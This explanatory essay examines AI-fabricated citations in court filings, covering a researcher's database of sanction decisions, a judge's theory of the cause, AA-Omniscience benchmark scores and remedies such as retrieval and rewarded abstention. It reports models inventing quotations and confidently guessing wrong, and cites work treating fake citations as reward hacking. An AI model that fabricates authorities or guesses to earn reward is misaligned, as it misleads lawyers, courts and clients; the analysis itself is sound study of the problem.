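Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

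The decline may be smaller than it looks. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in the database. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. A decision also comes some time after the filing it concerns, so an improvement in the tools would take a while to show in the data.

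The database counts decisions, including warnings, and Charlotin states that it doesn't cover every false citation in a court filing. It can't give an error rate, because that would require knowing how many filings used AI without any problem.

It also gives little information about which tools are at fault. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. Even a named tool may not be the source of the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the lawyer listed two legal services among the sources, and the court didn't determine which one had produced the mistakes.

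Some entries nevertheless suggest that retrieval hasn't eliminated invented cases. In late April 2026, courts dealt with seven invented cases in a filing linked to LexisNexis, three in one linked to its Protégé assistant, and one in a filing linked to CoCounsel. Errors like those in *Farris* may be becoming more typical. In February, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

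### A judge's theory of the cause

Courts usually punish the lawyer without discussing why the software went wrong. An exception is *Seither & Cherry Quad Cities, Inc. v. Oakland Automation, LLC* (2025), in which Judge F. Kay Behm of the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan considered briefs that cited real cases but included invented quotations and wrong summaries. Behm describes chatbots, including those made for lawyers, as "word guessers" that imitate patterns in text. In Behm's account, a model is right when the truth appears often in its training data. It will write that the Earth is round because most text says so, but in some contexts it will write that the Earth is flat.

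This is the training reading, and it is better than the bare slogan because it gives a reason why some answers are right. Behm also used it to predict that quotations and summaries will remain unreliable even as engineers get their tools to cite real cases. *Farris* fits that prediction closely.

But Behm goes too far in writing that a model has no way of "knowing" whether its sentence about a case is true. Probes often find signs of error in a model's activations, and Claude's "known answer" features seem to affect whether it answers. These signals are imperfect, but a developer can train a model to rely on them more. The opinion also leaves out retrieval, which gives a legal chatbot material beyond its training data.

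The companies and Behm started from nearly the same belief, that a language model predicts words and doesn't check facts. The companies concluded that a database would fix the problem, while Behm concluded that a lawyer must check every citation however good the tool is. The belief supports either conclusion, so we need a measurement like that of Magesh and colleagues to choose between them.

Behm's best argument is that judges may look up a case they don't recognise, but may assume a quotation is accurate if it is attributed to a real case they know. Retrieval could therefore make errors rarer but harder to notice. This argument doesn't depend on how models work. Behm ordered the lawyers to pay $1,485 and encouraged them to take a course on language models. The opinion contains no evidence that lawyers who hear the word-guesser explanation check their citations more carefully.

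### Why the most accurate model may be a poor choice

A law firm could instead look for a model that makes fewer errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this purpose, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business and other fields. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining doesn't change the score. The best of the first models tested scored only 4.8.

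When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, at 57%. But its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. GPT-5.5 must therefore have answered 37% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered only 6%.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and 37% wrong, so its rate is 37/43, or 86%. This means that the model usually guessed when it didn't have the right answer, not that 86% of its answers were wrong. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divides the 86% by the 57% accuracy and reports 1.51 false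 answers for every right one, but those percentages have different denominators. The correct ratio is 37/57, or 0.65.

The next table shows the calculated shares of right and wrong answers for five models. The hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Live in the Future, so those two rows are less certain. The last two rows can't be compared with the first three because they use version 1.1 of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

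| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 26 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 33 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the newer version, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Out of every 100 questions, Fable got about 9 more right than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A lawyer who risks sanctions should weigh wrong answers far more heavily than that, while someone collecting ideas to check later might prefer Fable.

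A low hallucination rate is no better as the only basis for choosing a model, because a program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but Artificial Analysis didn't place it among the top three for net score. Its net score can't have been above 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

### Five remedies and the beliefs behind them

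Each common explanation of fabrication points to a different remedy.

| Remedy | Belief about the cause | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | Random draws pick wrong words | Small and mixed effects on invented facts |
| Retrieval | The model doesn't look facts up | Fewer errors than GPT-4, but still 17% to 33% in 2024 |
| A larger model | The model hasn't learned enough | More right answers, but not always more abstention |
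| Rewarded abstention | Guessing earns more than admitting ignorance | Far fewer errors, but more unanswered questions |
| Checking by a person | Any | Can catch every kind of error, if someone does it properly |

The decoding experiments showed that setting the temperature to zero is the weakest remedy for invented facts. Larger models help. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cites an earlier finding that 55% of GPT-3.5's academic references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. The paper also points out that scale alone won't remove fabrication if rewards cause it.

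Early results on AA-Omniscience suggest that answering more questions correctly and guessing less often are separate improvements. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, possibly because of its size, reportedly 3 trillion parameters, while Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates.

Wei and colleagues showed with their three-way reward that training can improve the second directly, but their model then left many questions unanswered. This is inconvenient in a research tool, but a lawyer who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

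In principle, a retrieval tool could also decline to answer whenever its documents don't support an answer. Casetext's advertisement promised that CoCounsel would either answer from reliable sources or not "answer at all". The drafts in *Farris* show that a later product of the same name didn't always do this.

The remaining safeguard is for a person to check the work. They can find a nonexistent case by looking up the citation and an invented quotation by searching the opinion, but they have to read the opinion to find out that a summary is wrong. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project for comparing AI's work with court records. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's new court rule requires filers to verify that legal authorities exist and "are accurately cited". Howe's brief would have passed a rule that required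 only that the authorities exist.

Magesh and colleagues note that verifying every claim by hand undercuts the efficiency the tools are supposed to provide. A less thorough review can miss errors. Howe told the court that he had worked on CoCounsel's draft for six hours, but he filed it with all three false quotations still in it.
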